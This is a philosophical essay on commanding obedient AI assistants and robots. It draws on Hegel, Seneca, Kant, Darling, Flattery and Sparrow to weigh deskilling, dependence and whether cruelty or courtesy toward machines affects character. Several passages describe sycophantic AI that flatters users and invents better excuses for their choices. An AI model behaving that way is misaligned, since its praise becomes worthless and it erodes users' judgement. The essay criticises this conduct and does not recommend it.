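Joe Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, quotes the philosopher Robert Brandom's comparison of the lord to a celebrity who despises his fans and so tries to find self-respect in "a mirror of morons". An AI assistant differs from those fans because it knows more than its user about most subjects. But recognition is worth having only if whoever gives it is able to judge and free to withhold it. A sycophantic AI may be able to judge, but its makers trained it to please, so it isn't free to withhold praise and its praise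 is worth little.

Saunders, however, doubts that masters need to care about recognition from their slaves. Frantz Fanon, the anticolonial writer, observed that the master he knew laughed at the slave's consciousness and wanted "not recognition but work". Someone who asks an AI to draft a letter also wants the work done. Saunders also cites the Hegel scholar Allen Wood's objection that masters can recognise one another and go on despising everyone else. Both objections are stronger in the case of machines, because AI users can get recognition from friends and colleagues without excluding any human being. So Hegel's argument is a warning mainly for people who get most of their approval from machines.

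People also don't always feel contempt for machines that serve them. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, a chapter that applies Hegel to technology, draws on accounts of soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their own lives to save them. These soldiers treat the machine as an "other" in something like Hegel's sense, and their mistake, if it is one, is to value it too highly.

Stephen Cunniff offers a newer reading of Hegel that doesn't depend on recognition, and argues that the usual interpretations have little basis in the text. According to Cunniff, the master's highest end is complete control over a "living tool", so he gives absolute value to something he regards as a mere means. Like King Midas, he gets what he wished for in a form he despises. This could happen with a machine, since it doesn't require the tool to recognize its owner. But it could happen only to someone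 who wants control for its own sake, not to someone who just wants a letter drafted.

Saunders's main complaint is that Hegel misidentifies what is wrong with mastery. Saunders thinks the master's fault is that he dominates someone, which would be just as wrong if mastery made him perfectly content. If Saunders is right, the worst thing about mastery disappears when the servant is a machine that cannot be wronged. But Saunders also thinks that human beings need to rely on one another in a substantial sense, with trust and support on both sides, and that the master misses out on this.

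#### Dependence

The claim that the lord depends on the bondsman can mean very little. Saunders imagines a man who kicks Saunders's bicycle whenever he walks past it. The man depends on Saunders for the opportunity, but only in a sense that holds for any interaction. Saunders concedes that the lord depends more seriously on the bondsman's work, then wonders whether even this is true, since the lord might be able to work but prefer not to.

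That may describe the lord's first year. After twenty years, a man who could cook but preferred to have a cook will probably have forgotten much of what he knew, and his children may never have learned. Losing the skill can gradually turn his preference into a need, and he may notice only when the cook leaves.

In *The tragedy of the master*, Coeckelbergh (2015) applies Hegel's argument to automation. He argues that the main problem is that we remain masters, not that robots might enslave us, as people have long warned. Automation threatens to make us vulnerable, because we come to rely on it, and alienated, because it stands between us and nature. We also risk becoming automated masters ourselves.

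How serious this is depends on what people still do themselves. Coeckelbergh defines work as mixing one's labour with nature. By that definition, an operator who only monitors a machine is not working, but one who repairs it is, and he gains practical know-how from the repairs. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot also performs much of the action herself. By this measure, an owner who delegates everything is worse off than one who does his own repairs, even if the first is courteous and the second is rude.

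Coeckelbergh then criticises his own argument and questions whether "master" and "slave" are good terms for people and their technology. He thinks the discussion is useful partly because it directs attention to relations between humans, including power and unemployment. This seems right about current AI services, because a user may command his assistant all day but still depends on the company that runs it, which can change or withdraw it without asking him.

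### Knowing less than the clerk

Sabl's example of lost knowledge is putting a list in alphabetical order. A clerk with a thousand cards could search the whole pile for the first name, then search it again for the second, and so on. She soon finds it quicker to split the pile first, A to L on one side and M to Z on the other. Early programmers started from tricks like this. Quicksort, a standard method, picks one card, puts the cards that come before it in one pile and those that come after it in another, and repeats the process on each pile until nothing is left to split. For a thousand names in random order, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average, while the clerk's first method needs about 500,000. But if Quicksort keeps picking the card that comes first or last alphabetically in its pile, it also needs about 500,000, and nobody can tell which card will split a pile evenly without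 looking at the others.

The programmer thus knows everything the clerk knew and more, while the person who clicks "sort" in an email program knows less. She may think the job is easy, or that the computer is digging through the pile. Sabl compares her to a child who eats a ham sandwich without knowing that ham comes from pigs.

In Hegel's story, the bondsman has the skill that the lord lacks, and in Sabl's the programmer has it. With recent AI, there may be no human who has it. Engineers train a language model on data rather than writing out the procedures it follows, and they can only partly explain how it arrives at an answer. Things have improved in another respect, since a chatbot can now explain Quicksort to anyone who asks. Sabl thought that a computer able to discuss its own work would be like a colleague and would not make people more ignorant. But someone who just wants a sorted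 list has no need to ask for an explanation.

In *Letter 27*, from about AD 63, the Roman philosopher Seneca describes Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man who thought he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. Sabinus had such a bad memory that he forgot the names of Ulysses and Achilles, but he wanted to seem learned. He bought one slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of the nine lyric poets, at 100,000 sesterces apiece. He kept them at the foot of his couch during dinner and asked them for verses to repeat to his guests, but he often broke off in the middle of a word. Satellius, a hanger-on, told him that bookcases would have been cheaper. When Sabinus still insisted that he knew what his slaves knew, Satellius urged him to take up wrestling. Sabinus, who was thin and sickly, protested that he could scarcely stay alive, and Satellius reminded him how many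 healthy slaves he had.

A master can more easily mistake his slave's knowledge for his own than believe he can wrestle because his slave can, and Hegel's account helps to explain why. Hegel writes that what the bondsman does is "properly an action on the part of the master", since the bondsman acts only on the master's will. Sabinus reasoned this way about reciting Homer, and someone who has an AI write his essay can do the same with the essay. Seneca says that literary learning allows outside help, but that nobody can borrow or buy a sound mind.

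Arthur-Montagne (2026), in *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”*, compares Sabinus with students who rely on ChatGPT. She also describes Herodes Atticus, a Roman senator whose son could not learn the alphabet. Herodes raised 24 slave boys alongside him, each named after a letter. His treatment of those boys was appalling, but he did it so that his son would learn to read, whereas Sabinus bought his slaves to avoid learning anything himself. People can use AI in either way, as a tutor or as a substitute for learning. Arthur-Montagne also argues that artificial intelligence has always depended on hidden labour. If so, a person who wrongs no machine may still be overlooking the people whose work went into it.

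### What is special about command

An obvious objection is that every division of labour creates ignorance and dependence. Most patients don't know how to remove an appendix, and nobody thinks that surgeons corrupt them. Sabl accepts the point. He wants people to avoid "the illusion of mastering tasks that we do not understand", not to learn how to do every task. When we know that we depend on other people's skill, we can appreciate that their work is difficult and resembles our own. A man with a hammer knows that he supplies the aim and the hammer supplies the hardness, but Sabl compares a computer to a hammer that makes people think "their arms are made of steel".

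Sabl's remedy is to treat the computer as a tool and its use as a craft. He quotes Albert Camus on the truck driver who is not humiliated by his vehicle because he knows it thoroughly. Yet Sabl admits that programs have become too large for one person to know by heart and that ordinary users see little of the craft. He recommends teaching the history of computing, much as the philosopher John Dewey had pupils pull seeds out of cotton by hand so they would understand why the cotton gin mattered.

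The illusion of mastery is a real fault, but it isn't limited to people who give orders. A student who copies from an encyclopedia can suffer from it, and a modest slaveholder might not. If command does some harm of its own, the harm must come from how an obedient servant differs from a surgeon. The surgeon can refuse to operate, or tell the patient that his self-diagnosis is wrong. She also expects payment, which the patient has to earn by being useful to somebody else, so he keeps a skill of his own and deals with her as an equal. The owner of an obedient servant doesn't have to persuade it or offer it anything in return, and if it can do nearly everything, he may not need to keep any skill.

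This account of the harm is better but limited. A washing machine doesn't refuse or ask for payment either, and that doesn't harm its owners. A machine that never resists harms its user only when it replaces dealings with people who would have resisted, as when someone takes his plans to a chatbot and stops showing them to a colleague. The harm would then come from missing the colleague's objections, and he could avoid it by continuing to ask her.

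### Handing over judgement

Sabl's user decides that she wants the list sorted, even though she doesn't know how the sorting works. Some recent writers worry that people will hand over such decisions too. Time (2026) describes "cognitive surrender", which means accepting an AI's output without scrutiny or any intuition of one's own. The term comes from a paper co-written by Steven Shaw of the University of Pennsylvania. People who offload memory or navigation generally stay in control, but surrender occurs, Shaw says, when "you're just following". He thinks it is often sensible to rely on AI for structured tasks like coding, and worries only about questions that have no right answer and that people can only decide for themselves.

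In that case the person in command ends up taking orders. Rousseau wrote that a man who believes himself the master of others is more a slave than they are, and surrender would make this fairly literally true. Surrender also undermines Ober's plan. He reports Aristotle's view that free people who take commands all their lives become "slaves by practice" and lose the ability to reason about their own interests. Ober wanted machines to save people from this, but people could also end up this way by doing whatever their machines suggest.

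People could lose moral judgement in the same way. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, writes about "moral de-skilling", an idea he takes from a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. People become good at moral decisions through experience and practice, so if they delegate those decisions to AI, they will get worse at them unless they make an effort not to. They would lose the practical wisdom that the stunted master lacks.

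The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from other skills. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) discusses an MIT Media Lab study in which people who relied on language models to write essays gradually showed less originality and remembered less of their own work. The memory result is unsurprising, since the participants did not really write the essays, and writing an essay is quite different from deciding whether to forgive a friend.

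Personal effort may also not be enough. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, describes "capacity-hostile environments", in which AI hinders people from developing their human capacities. If everyone at a firm uses AI to make decisions, an employee who wants to practise her own judgement may have few chances to do so. The media ethicist Charles Ess worries about people who never acquire these capacities. Referring to *Brave New World*, Ess says that such people would not suffer from being unfree, because they would never have learned what it meant to pursue autonomy. Like Jefferson's child, they would grow up with the master's habits, but the adults around them would not be exercising judgement either, so they would have nothing to imitate.

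Against this, Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* points out that people have always offloaded mental work. Writing weakened memory, but no one wants to give up writing, and mathematicians needed a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976 because no human could check all the cases. On this view, AI will cause some abilities to wither, and people have to decide which losses to accept. Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures is supposed to help them decide, because the higher ones engage reasoning, imagination and moral feeling.

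By that test, the clerk's skill at alphabetising is no great loss. Judgement is different, because people need it to decide which of their other abilities they can afford to lose. But deferring to the machine is what threatens judgement, and that has little to do with whether the machine is obedient. An AI that could refuse orders would do the same damage if people let it think for them, and an obedient one might do less if its owner told it to argue with him and then listened.

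## Kant's indirect duties, from dogs to robots

Immanuel Kant thought that people could damage themselves by mistreating something they could not wrong. He had animals in mind, but several writers on technology have since used his argument to claim that people should not abuse robots. If they are right, being cruel to a machine can make a person worse even though it does not harm the machine. But an owner who only gives orders, and does so courteously, is not cruel, so it is much less clear that Kant's argument applies to him.

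### The old dog and the crystal

In his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as students' notes, Kant imagines a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. In Kant's view, the man breaks no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but the act is inhuman and damages the humanity the man ought to show other people. He argues that the dog's long service resembles a loyal servant's, so the master should reward it by keeping the dog until it dies. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) quotes a later translation in which Kant calls such service "an analogue of merit".

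Kant thought that people have duties only to beings who can govern themselves by reason. He knew that dogs feel pain but did not think this gave people duties to them. In his view, people have duties regarding dogs only because kindness to animals and kindness to people draw on the same feelings. His evidence for this is thin. He cites William Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty* (1751), which begin with a child pinching an animal's tail and end in murder, but Hogarth made up these events as a warning. Kant also repeats a story that England kept butchers and doctors off juries because their work had made them callous about death. If true, the story would suggest that people can lose sympathy without being cruel, since doctors mean to help.

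Kant returned to the subject in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:443 in the standard edition). *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) identifies this section as the only text on animal ethics that he authorised himself. He writes that cruelty to animals violates a human being's duty to himself, because it "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering" and weakens a natural disposition that helps him to treat other people morally. He allows people to kill animals quickly and to make them work within their strength, but he abhors painful experiments done for mere speculation when there is another way to reach the same end. He also considers gratitude to an old horse a duty about the horse, but thinks people are mistaken if they believe they owe it to the horse.

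In the same section, Kant condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals and plants, because it weakens people's disposition to love something without wanting to use it. In the earlier lectures, he had given the more practical reason that somebody else might have a use for the thing. In *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, Guyer (1991) describes the lecture passage as Kant reporting a typical view to his students.

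A crystal doesn't suffer or even seem to suffer, so Kant must have thought that people could damage more than their sympathy by destroying one. This part of his view offers little help with robot servants, because people own them to use them, and scrapping a dented vacuum cleaner doesn't make anyone less able to love a crystal. An argument against abusing robots therefore has to start from Kant's example of the dog.

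### Duties to oneself and to others

Kant gives two reasons for not being cruel to animals. The first is that the cruelty spills over, making people hard in their dealings with other humans, to whom they owe better. The second is that people owe it to themselves to become better, and cruelty makes them worse even if no other human suffers for it.

Most readers have attributed only the first reason to Kant. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, thinks this misses the most important part of Kant's view. A man who has lost some of his sympathy may find it harder to do his duty to other people, but he can still do it. Kant describes a benefactor who is cold by temperament and helps people purely from duty. If sympathy were only an aid to duty, preserving it would be merely advisable, but Kant says people have a duty to refrain from cruelty. Svoboda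 traces this duty to the duty to strive for one's own moral perfection, which forbids people to weaken their own virtues, such as benevolence.

The two reasons lead to different conclusions about a man whom Svoboda calls the "principled anthropocentrist". He has trained himself to believe that harm to animals doesn't matter, and he tortures kittens for amusement while treating people as well as ever. If spillover were the only reason against cruelty, he would have no reason to stop. Svoboda says he does have a reason, because torturing kittens erodes his benevolence.

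That answer is convincing for kittens, because a benevolent person cares about any creature whose life can go well or badly, but it doesn't work for a robot with no welfare. If smashing such a robot makes a man less benevolent, it must make him less benevolent toward people or animals. So for machines that feel nothing, the duty to oneself depends on almost the same psychological claim as the duty to others. The main difference is that the duty to oneself would still bind a man alone on an island with his robot, even if he will never meet anyone to mistreat. We can avoid the psychological claim altogether. Coeckelbergh (2021) points out in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* that we can, as Robert Sparrow does, use a virtue argument to condemn kicking a robot without predicting any effect on humans.

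### The argument for protecting robots

Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab brought Kant into the debate about robots and the law in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), which considers giving robotic companions limited legal protection modeled on animal abuse laws. She takes from Kant the idea that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, and argues that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. She makes a different argument in a passage quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013). If society protects animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' capacities, it could protect social robots for the same reason. This argument doesn't depend on anybody's character, and it wouldn't support protecting a robot that nobody liked.

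Flattery (2024), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, gives the fullest statement of the Kantian argument. He assumes that a being has moral status only if it can feel and that robots never will. By "sentient-like" robots he means robots that look and behave as if they felt something. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly.
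2. People ought to avoid doing what makes them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Treating a robot "badly" means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. Flattery assumes the second premise and defends the first as plausible, though he knows of no study showing such an effect.

### Resemblance and belief

David Levy, who had warned about treating robots in suspect ways, objects to the comparison with animals because animals can suffer and robots can't. Flattery replies that Kant wanted animals spared for the sake of humans, not because animals suffer. People see a likeness between a dog's pain and a human's, so the habits they form with dogs also affect how they treat humans. They can see much the same likeness in a robot dog that yelps and limps.

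This answers Levy, but it changes Kant's condition. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant says people have duties regarding animals when the animals' acts "spring from the same principles" as human acts. He thought that a dog's loyalty really was something like a man's. Flattery requires only that the robot seem to feel, so a robot programmed to whimper satisfies his condition but not Kant's. This may not matter for the first premise, since appearances could affect people's feelings whether or not the robot feels anything. It matters more for gratitude, because it is odd to say that a machine has earned a comfortable retirement by seeming loyal.

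Flattery also differs from Kant by making moral status depend on feeling. For Kant it depends on rational self-government, so an AI that could govern itself by reason would be a person even if it felt nothing, and people would owe it duties directly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion from Rawls. A Kantian could therefore apply the argument about dogs only to machines that can't govern themselves by reason, and would have to treat the others as persons.

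Paula Sweeney's objection is harder to answer. People believe an animal yelps because it is in pain, but they don't believe this about a robot, so a man who kicks robots might acquire only a habit of kicking things he knows feel nothing. Flattery replies that people's moral reactions are not very sensitive to such beliefs. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicks its robot dog, Spot, which scrambles to keep its footing. Many viewers were upset, although nobody thought Spot could suffer. In workshops, Darling had groups of people play for about 45 minutes with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs, and then told them to punish the robots. The participants were uncomfortable and resisted, and when she told them to destroy the Pleos, they all refused.

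This is good evidence that people can feel sorry for something they know is a machine, but the first premise also requires that people who repeatedly override the feeling come to feel less for human beings. Darling's participants did not override it, and people who did might learn to suppress it only for robots. Medical students get used to cutting up bodies, but most still wince when a friend is hurt. The principled anthropocentrist already distinguishes this sharply between people and kittens, and a distinction between people and machines should be easier to maintain because it is accurate.

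Flattery reasonably answers that people rely on quick reactions because they don't have time to think about every encounter. If a man has blunted those reactions, his correct beliefs about robots may come too late to help him. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* makes the related point that we deal with dogs using the same skills and habits we develop for dealing with people. This is truer of a talking assistant than of a robot dog, since people learn to talk almost entirely from one another. But a text assistant has no body and does not flinch, and Flattery thinks physical presence makes a robot's apparent feelings more convincing. So his argument may apply less to the text assistants most people command than to robots, which few people own.

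### Dolls, drinks and game characters

If people ought to avoid everything that might make them treat others worse, they will have to give up a great deal, including pulling the arms off dolls, which look like people, and playing shooting games, in which a player may kill hundreds of characters in an evening. Flattery considers a broader version of this objection. Drinking more than a little alcohol makes people more likely to behave badly, and so perhaps does working in a stressful job such as policing, but hardly anyone would ban either.

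He replies that the argument gives most reason for concern about robots that closely resemble people or animals, and that any moral principle raises the question of how much of it to put into law. He also thinks robots may affect people more than game characters do because robots are physical objects. That is reasonable, but it means the argument applies by degree, and would also cover a lifelike doll if people reacted to it strongly enough.

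The argument can reasonably cover dolls, as long as it gives only a reason against mistreating them and not a prohibition. Parents tell children to be gentle with dolls, partly in the hope that they will be gentle with babies. The argument becomes absurd when combined with a very cautious principle. The philosopher Susan Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, says that laws must require respectful treatment of things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse toward each other. There is some chance of this with almost anything, including board games.

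Spillover could also be beneficial. If kicking a robot let some people work off their anger and made them gentler toward others, the second premise would not count against it, and they might even have reason to continue out of concern for others. Kant would probably have found this repugnant, but the version of his argument that mentions only other people can't rule it out. Anyone who relies on that version therefore has to accept whatever the evidence shows about how kicking robots affects people's treatment of each other.

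### Rights for robots or rules for people

Flattery calls the protections that would follow "rights", by which he means any protections that a society gives through its laws or well-established norms. In this sense, a robot could have a right without being able to claim anything. The protections would mainly restrict what people, including owners, may do to robots, just as laws against animal abuse restrict what owners may do to their animals. Property law already forbids a man to smash his neighbour's robot but lets him smash his own, and the argument applies equally to both.

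Even so, the argument does not show that laws protecting robots are the best remedy. People could reduce the risk by restraining themselves or by not making the robots, which, unlike dogs, exist only because people build them. Flattery argues that if sentient-like robots endanger human character, it makes little sense to produce them and then pass laws to protect them. He proposes that designers should, other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will deal with. Adding a transparent panel that shows the circuits wouldn't be enough, because people can react to a whimpering robot even when they can see that it is a machine. Owners who treat a Roomba as a pet don't undermine his proposal, because they choose to treat it that way and he wants to avoid involuntary reactions.

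He allows exceptions, for instance when a robot in health care needs humanlike features to do its job. That exception could cover most conversational AI, because people want to speak to it in ordinary language and have it answer the same way. Designers could still leave out the sighs, apologies and expressions of delight. This would address cruelty toward the assistant but not any effects of commanding it, since it would be just as obedient.

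### The wrong reason for kindness

Arthur Schopenhauer found Kant's view revolting because he thought it reduced animals to a means of practising the sympathy people owe each other. Peter Singer raises a similar objection, which Svoboda discusses. Kindness to animals may well go together with kindness to people, but Singer thinks it speciesist to call this the real reason for being kind to animals, when the obvious reason is that cruelty hurts them.

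Svoboda answers a version of this objection, that a person who spares animals for the sake of his own virtue is selfish. He argues that nobody can become benevolent while ignoring how others fare, just as nobody can become a good friend while ignoring what his friend needs. Someone who sets out to become benevolent therefore has to start caring about animals themselves. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but it answers Singer less well, because the animal's pain still gives people a reason only through their duty to improve themselves.

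Schopenhauer's complaint has no force against kindness to a machine that feels nothing. Such a machine really could be a prop for practising sympathy, and the Kantian reason for treating it kindly doesn't displace a better one. Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel still object that protecting robots for our own sake treats them as mere instruments. Flattery replies that this objection begs the question, since the Kantian argument starts by assuming that robots can't be wronged. He is right, but his reply depends on that assumption, and an owner who can't tell whether his AI feels anything isn't entitled to make it.

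### Polite orders

An owner who never kicks his robot, thanks it for its work, and keeps it after it breaks down has done everything that Kant asks of the dog's master. Kant didn't object to the master giving orders, since he thought people could put animals to work. Korsgaard quotes an essay in which Kant imagines the first human being to tell a sheep that its pelt is for his use and not its own. The man becomes aware of a "prerogative" over all the animals. Korsgaard explains that Kant connects this moment with the discovery that human beings must treat one another as ends in themselves. In this account, using things that aren't persons goes along with respecting persons. A Kantian could even say that people who give orders to machines and make requests of each other are keeping the distinction between things and persons clear.

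At a talk described in *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (2013), Jessa Lingel, a researcher at Microsoft, asked Darling whether an argument for protecting robots might also support labour protections for them. Darling answered that rights should follow needs and that there is no evidence that robots mind working long hours. Lingel suggested that a Kantian argument might apply to labour as well, if the aim is for people to treat human workers well. Lingel's position seems more consistent, because robots don't mind being smashed either, as far as anyone knows, and Kant's argument was supposed to protect them anyway.

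Flattery's definition of bad treatment appears to support her. It would be wrong to own a person who could never refuse or leave, however polite the owner was, so by his definition keeping a humanlike machine in that position counts as treating it badly. But his reason for expecting an effect on humans does not apply here. He thinks cruelty to robots is dangerous because people have to suppress their natural reaction to apparent distress, and an assistant that sounds happy to help gives its owner no such reaction to suppress.

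A Kantian who condemns giving orders as such needs the further premise that people who regularly get obedience from something that talks like a person come to expect it from persons. On this premise, the owner loses the habit of asking, or the readiness to take no for an answer, rather than his aversion to suffering. Douglass's explanation of Captain Anthony's impatience gives the premise some support, but Anthony was dealing with people who had wills of their own. A man whose car has responded reliably to him for forty years can still ask his wife whether she wants to go for a drive, but the premise is more plausible for a machine that he talks to the way he talks to her.

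Kant thinks a dog's service deserves a reward because it resembles merit, but he never suggests freeing the dog. His analogy therefore may not support freeing an AI on the grounds that its obedience resembles enslavement. The resemblance would be closer if the AI showed signs of wanting something else and its owner overrode them. A designer could prevent that by building an AI that never shows reluctance, like Petersen's contented laundry robot. On Kant's argument, such a robot would be safer for its owner's character than one that obeyed but complained, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to use Kant against servile AI.

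Kant also describes a separate duty to avoid arrogance, the attitude of a person who puts himself above others. The *Lectures on Ethics* distinguish proper pride, the refusal to bow to anyone, from the haughtiness of someone who feels superior to other people and undervalues them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, the arrogant man demands that others think little of themselves in comparison with him, and so denies them the respect he owes every human being. Kant adds that such a man is abject at heart, because he would not expect others to grovel unless he were ready to grovel himself if his luck turned.

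This describes many slaveholders well, but it needn't describe the owner of a machine. A machine that isn't a person has no claim to respect and can't think little of itself, so its owner can order it about without being arrogant toward it. He also doesn't have to suppose that anyone would grovel in its place, because he knows that a company built it to defer. He would violate the duty to avoid arrogance only if he became arrogant toward people. The duty explains why that would be bad, but showing that it will happen requires the same premise about expecting obedience.

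Recent work on what Kant calls self-conceit gives some help in judging how likely obedient AI is to corrupt its users. Thomason describes self-conceit as the belief that others should respect us for some talent or trait and not simply as fellow moral persons. Owning slaves gave a planter a rank that his poorer neighbours lacked. A chatbot defers to anybody with an account, so its deference gives no user a reason to feel superior to other users. In *Delusions of Virtue*, Moran (2014) treats imperiousness as a symptom of a deeper failure, in which a person insists on his own conclusions no matter what. An AI could easily make this failure worse by agreeing with him, but through flattery rather than obedience.

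In his lectures on moral self-conceit, Kant says that people come to think themselves morally good by reworking the moral law until it fits their inclinations and convenience, and he calls the result an incurable hallucination. A person doing this alone has to invent his own excuses, and a friend may tell him they are poor. If he asks a sycophantic AI whether he was right to miss his brother's wedding, it can supply better excuses than he would have thought of, and he can keep asking, however politely, until he is satisfied.

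## Cruelty to a machine as a vice in itself

Later writers drew on Kant to argue against abusing robots. Their argument depends on the prediction that people who abuse robots will come to treat other people worse. Virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it comes from, does not need this prediction. If a man enjoys "torturing" a robot, he may already be cruel, even if he is gentle with every person and animal he ever meets. This is the expressive version of the corruption argument. Its defenders still have to answer Petersen by explaining what is vicious about an act that has no victim.

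Anyone who argues that mistreating a machine is a vice in itself also has to identify the vice. A man who beats a machine may be showing cruelty, meaning a taste for suffering, or contempt for the people the machine resembles. Neither charge applies to an owner who is always courteous to his machine, so he can be faulted only if wanting to command it is itself vicious.

### Sparrow's three cases

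Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, feelings and fantasies, so a cruel man is still cruel when he has nobody to hurt. Sparrow thinks only a cruel person would enjoy torturing a robot. He doesn't deny that such a person may go on to hurt people, but he avoids relying on that claim because he expects debate about it to end in the same deadlock as the dispute over violent media.

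Some people who watched the Boston Dynamics employee kick Spot didn't think he did anything wrong, and he was only showing that the robot could keep its balance. So Sparrow imagines a robot dog that looks much more like a real dog and flinches, cowers and cries out. A man beats it, grows more and more enraged, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow thinks it is hard not to find this reprehensible, even if the man owns the robot and bought it for this purpose.

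The man's rage makes his vice harder to name. Someone who smashes a printer because it jammed again has a bad temper, but he isn't being cruel to the printer. The man with the bat is different if he bought a robot dog that cries out because he wanted to hear it cry. He is then enjoying the idea of an animal in pain, which is how Petersen explains the vice. Cruelty needs a victim, but an imagined one is enough, as with the man and the doll in Sabl's example. By the same reasoning, someone who imagines no victim isn't cruel, however roughly he handles the machine.

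In the next case, a man owns a black robot butler and a white one. He speaks politely to the white one and treats it gently, but he orders the black one around brusquely, often swears at it, and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this both racist and wrong.

The beating may be cruel in the same way as beating the dog, but the man would be racist without it. If he never hit or shouted at either butler, but said "please" only to the white one, he would still be showing contempt for black people. He can be courteous to a machine, and he withholds that courtesy from the black butler because of its colour. His politeness to the white butler doesn't count in his favour, because the insult lies in treating the two differently.

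Suppose the man in Sparrow's case becomes equally polite to both. He still commands them as completely as before, but nothing in the case is left to criticise. Commanding is easier to condemn in a variation where a man buys only black robot butlers, because he likes to have them wait on him, and never says a harsh word to them. He is enjoying an imitation of slavery, and his good manners may be part of the enjoyment. Here the vice does lie in commanding, but only because he imagines that he is commanding people. Someone who bought the same butlers because the shop had no others would give the same orders without imagining this.

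In Sparrow's last case, your former partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out. He adds that your distress can't be what makes it wrong, because if the act were otherwise innocent, it would be unclear why it should upset you so much. The vice seems to combine cruelty with a wish to dominate, since your former partner is acting out overriding your will. The robot has no will, so your former partner has to pretend that it is you and that you refuse. Most people who use an obedient machine have no wish to dominate, and would find simulated objections a nuisance.

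Sparrow relies on intuitions in all three cases, and it is hard to infer a vice from a fantasy. An actor, for example, may enjoy playing a torturer without being cruel. Sparrow could answer that the actor enjoys giving a good performance, while the man with the robot dog enjoys the pain he imagines. The distinction is fair, but an observer often can't tell which of these a person is enjoying, and the person himself may not be sure. Sparrow's argument is therefore safer for examining one's own pleasures than for accusing someone else.

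### Why kindness to a robot might not count

Sparrow argues that people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but not real virtues. He imagines an owner who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it in a kind voice. He finds nothing in this to admire. He allows that she might become kinder by practising on the robot, but he denies that the practice is itself kindness.

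Sparrow supports this asymmetry partly by observing that virtue is easier to fake than vice. Aristotle held that people can go wrong in many ways but go right in only one. Sparrow infers that an apparent virtue is more likely to be false than an apparent vice. Mistakes about vice also do more harm. If nobody notices that a woman is generous, she will probably go on being generous, but if nobody notices that a man is cruel, he will go on hurting people. Sparrow concludes that we should be more suspicious of apparent virtue.

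He finds the same pattern in how we judge failed attempts. We think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even when the would-be murderer is hopelessly incompetent, but we don't think attempted help is nearly as good as help. If the attempt to help was hopeless from the start, we begin to doubt that the person really meant to help. Attempts to hurt a robot or make it happy always fail, but the failure reduces the credit for kindness much more than the blame for cruelty. Sparrow admits that this explains only why kindness to robots deserves less credit, not why it would deserve none.

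He turns to practical wisdom for that. It includes knowing how the world works as well as what is good. Being kind means trying to make some creature's life go better, and a person with practical wisdom would know that she can't do this for a robot, so she wouldn't direct her kindness there. Cruelty doesn't require such wisdom. A man who sticks pins into a wax figure of his neighbour is still malicious, even though he is badly wrong about how injuries happen.

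Sparrow allows some exceptions. Someone who winces when she sees a man kick a robot dog may be reacting out of concern for real dogs, in which case her wince is evidence of a kind disposition. It is harder to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs. If a person reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal, her kindness to it might be genuine, but Sparrow thought robots were a long way from being able to cause that mistake for more than a moment.

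Sparrow was thinking about whether a robot could pass for a living thing. But a person can know she is talking to an AI and still reasonably be unsure whether it feels anything. Her courtesy would then rest on an accurate view of the evidence, and his objection to it would be much weaker.

His argument also depends on using kindness as the example. Patience, unlike kindness, doesn't have to benefit anyone else. If an assistant misunderstands a woman four times and she explains what she wants a fifth time without snapping, she has really kept her temper. She isn't mistaken about what the machine is, and it doesn't need to appreciate her restraint. In Douglass's account, Captain Anthony never acquired this virtue. Owners of servile AI can therefore practise at least one relevant virtue on it, although they would have little occasion to if it never misunderstood them.

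### Coeckelbergh on knowledge and training

Coeckelbergh rejects the asymmetry. He argues that even if people condemn vice more readily than they praise virtue, it doesn't follow that they should. Perhaps they should give more praise to people who are kind to robots, since praise helps people become virtuous.

Sparrow also argues that vice requires knowledge. A person who deliberately does wrong has to know how to do it and why it is wrong, and if she knows neither, we would hardly call her vicious. This is partly right, since the man with the wax figure must at least know what it is to hurt someone. But he doesn't need to know whether his pins will work, which is the kind of knowledge Sparrow has in mind.

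Coeckelbergh's best example is the flight simulator. Pilots learn real skills in a simulator without leaving the ground, and many philosophers think that virtue resembles a skill. A person who knows that a robot feels nothing could still treat it kindly in order to become kinder to people. She would be choosing a sensible means to a good end, as practical wisdom requires.

Sparrow can accept most of this, because he never denied that people might learn kindness from robots. A pilot who lands safely in a simulator has shown that she can fly, but she hasn't carried any passengers. Similarly, someone who is gentle with a robot may be learning or displaying a gentle manner without having been kind to anyone. The two philosophers then differ mainly over whether to call the training "kindness". Whether the training works is a separate question, and answering it requires the sort of causal claim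 Sparrow set out to avoid.

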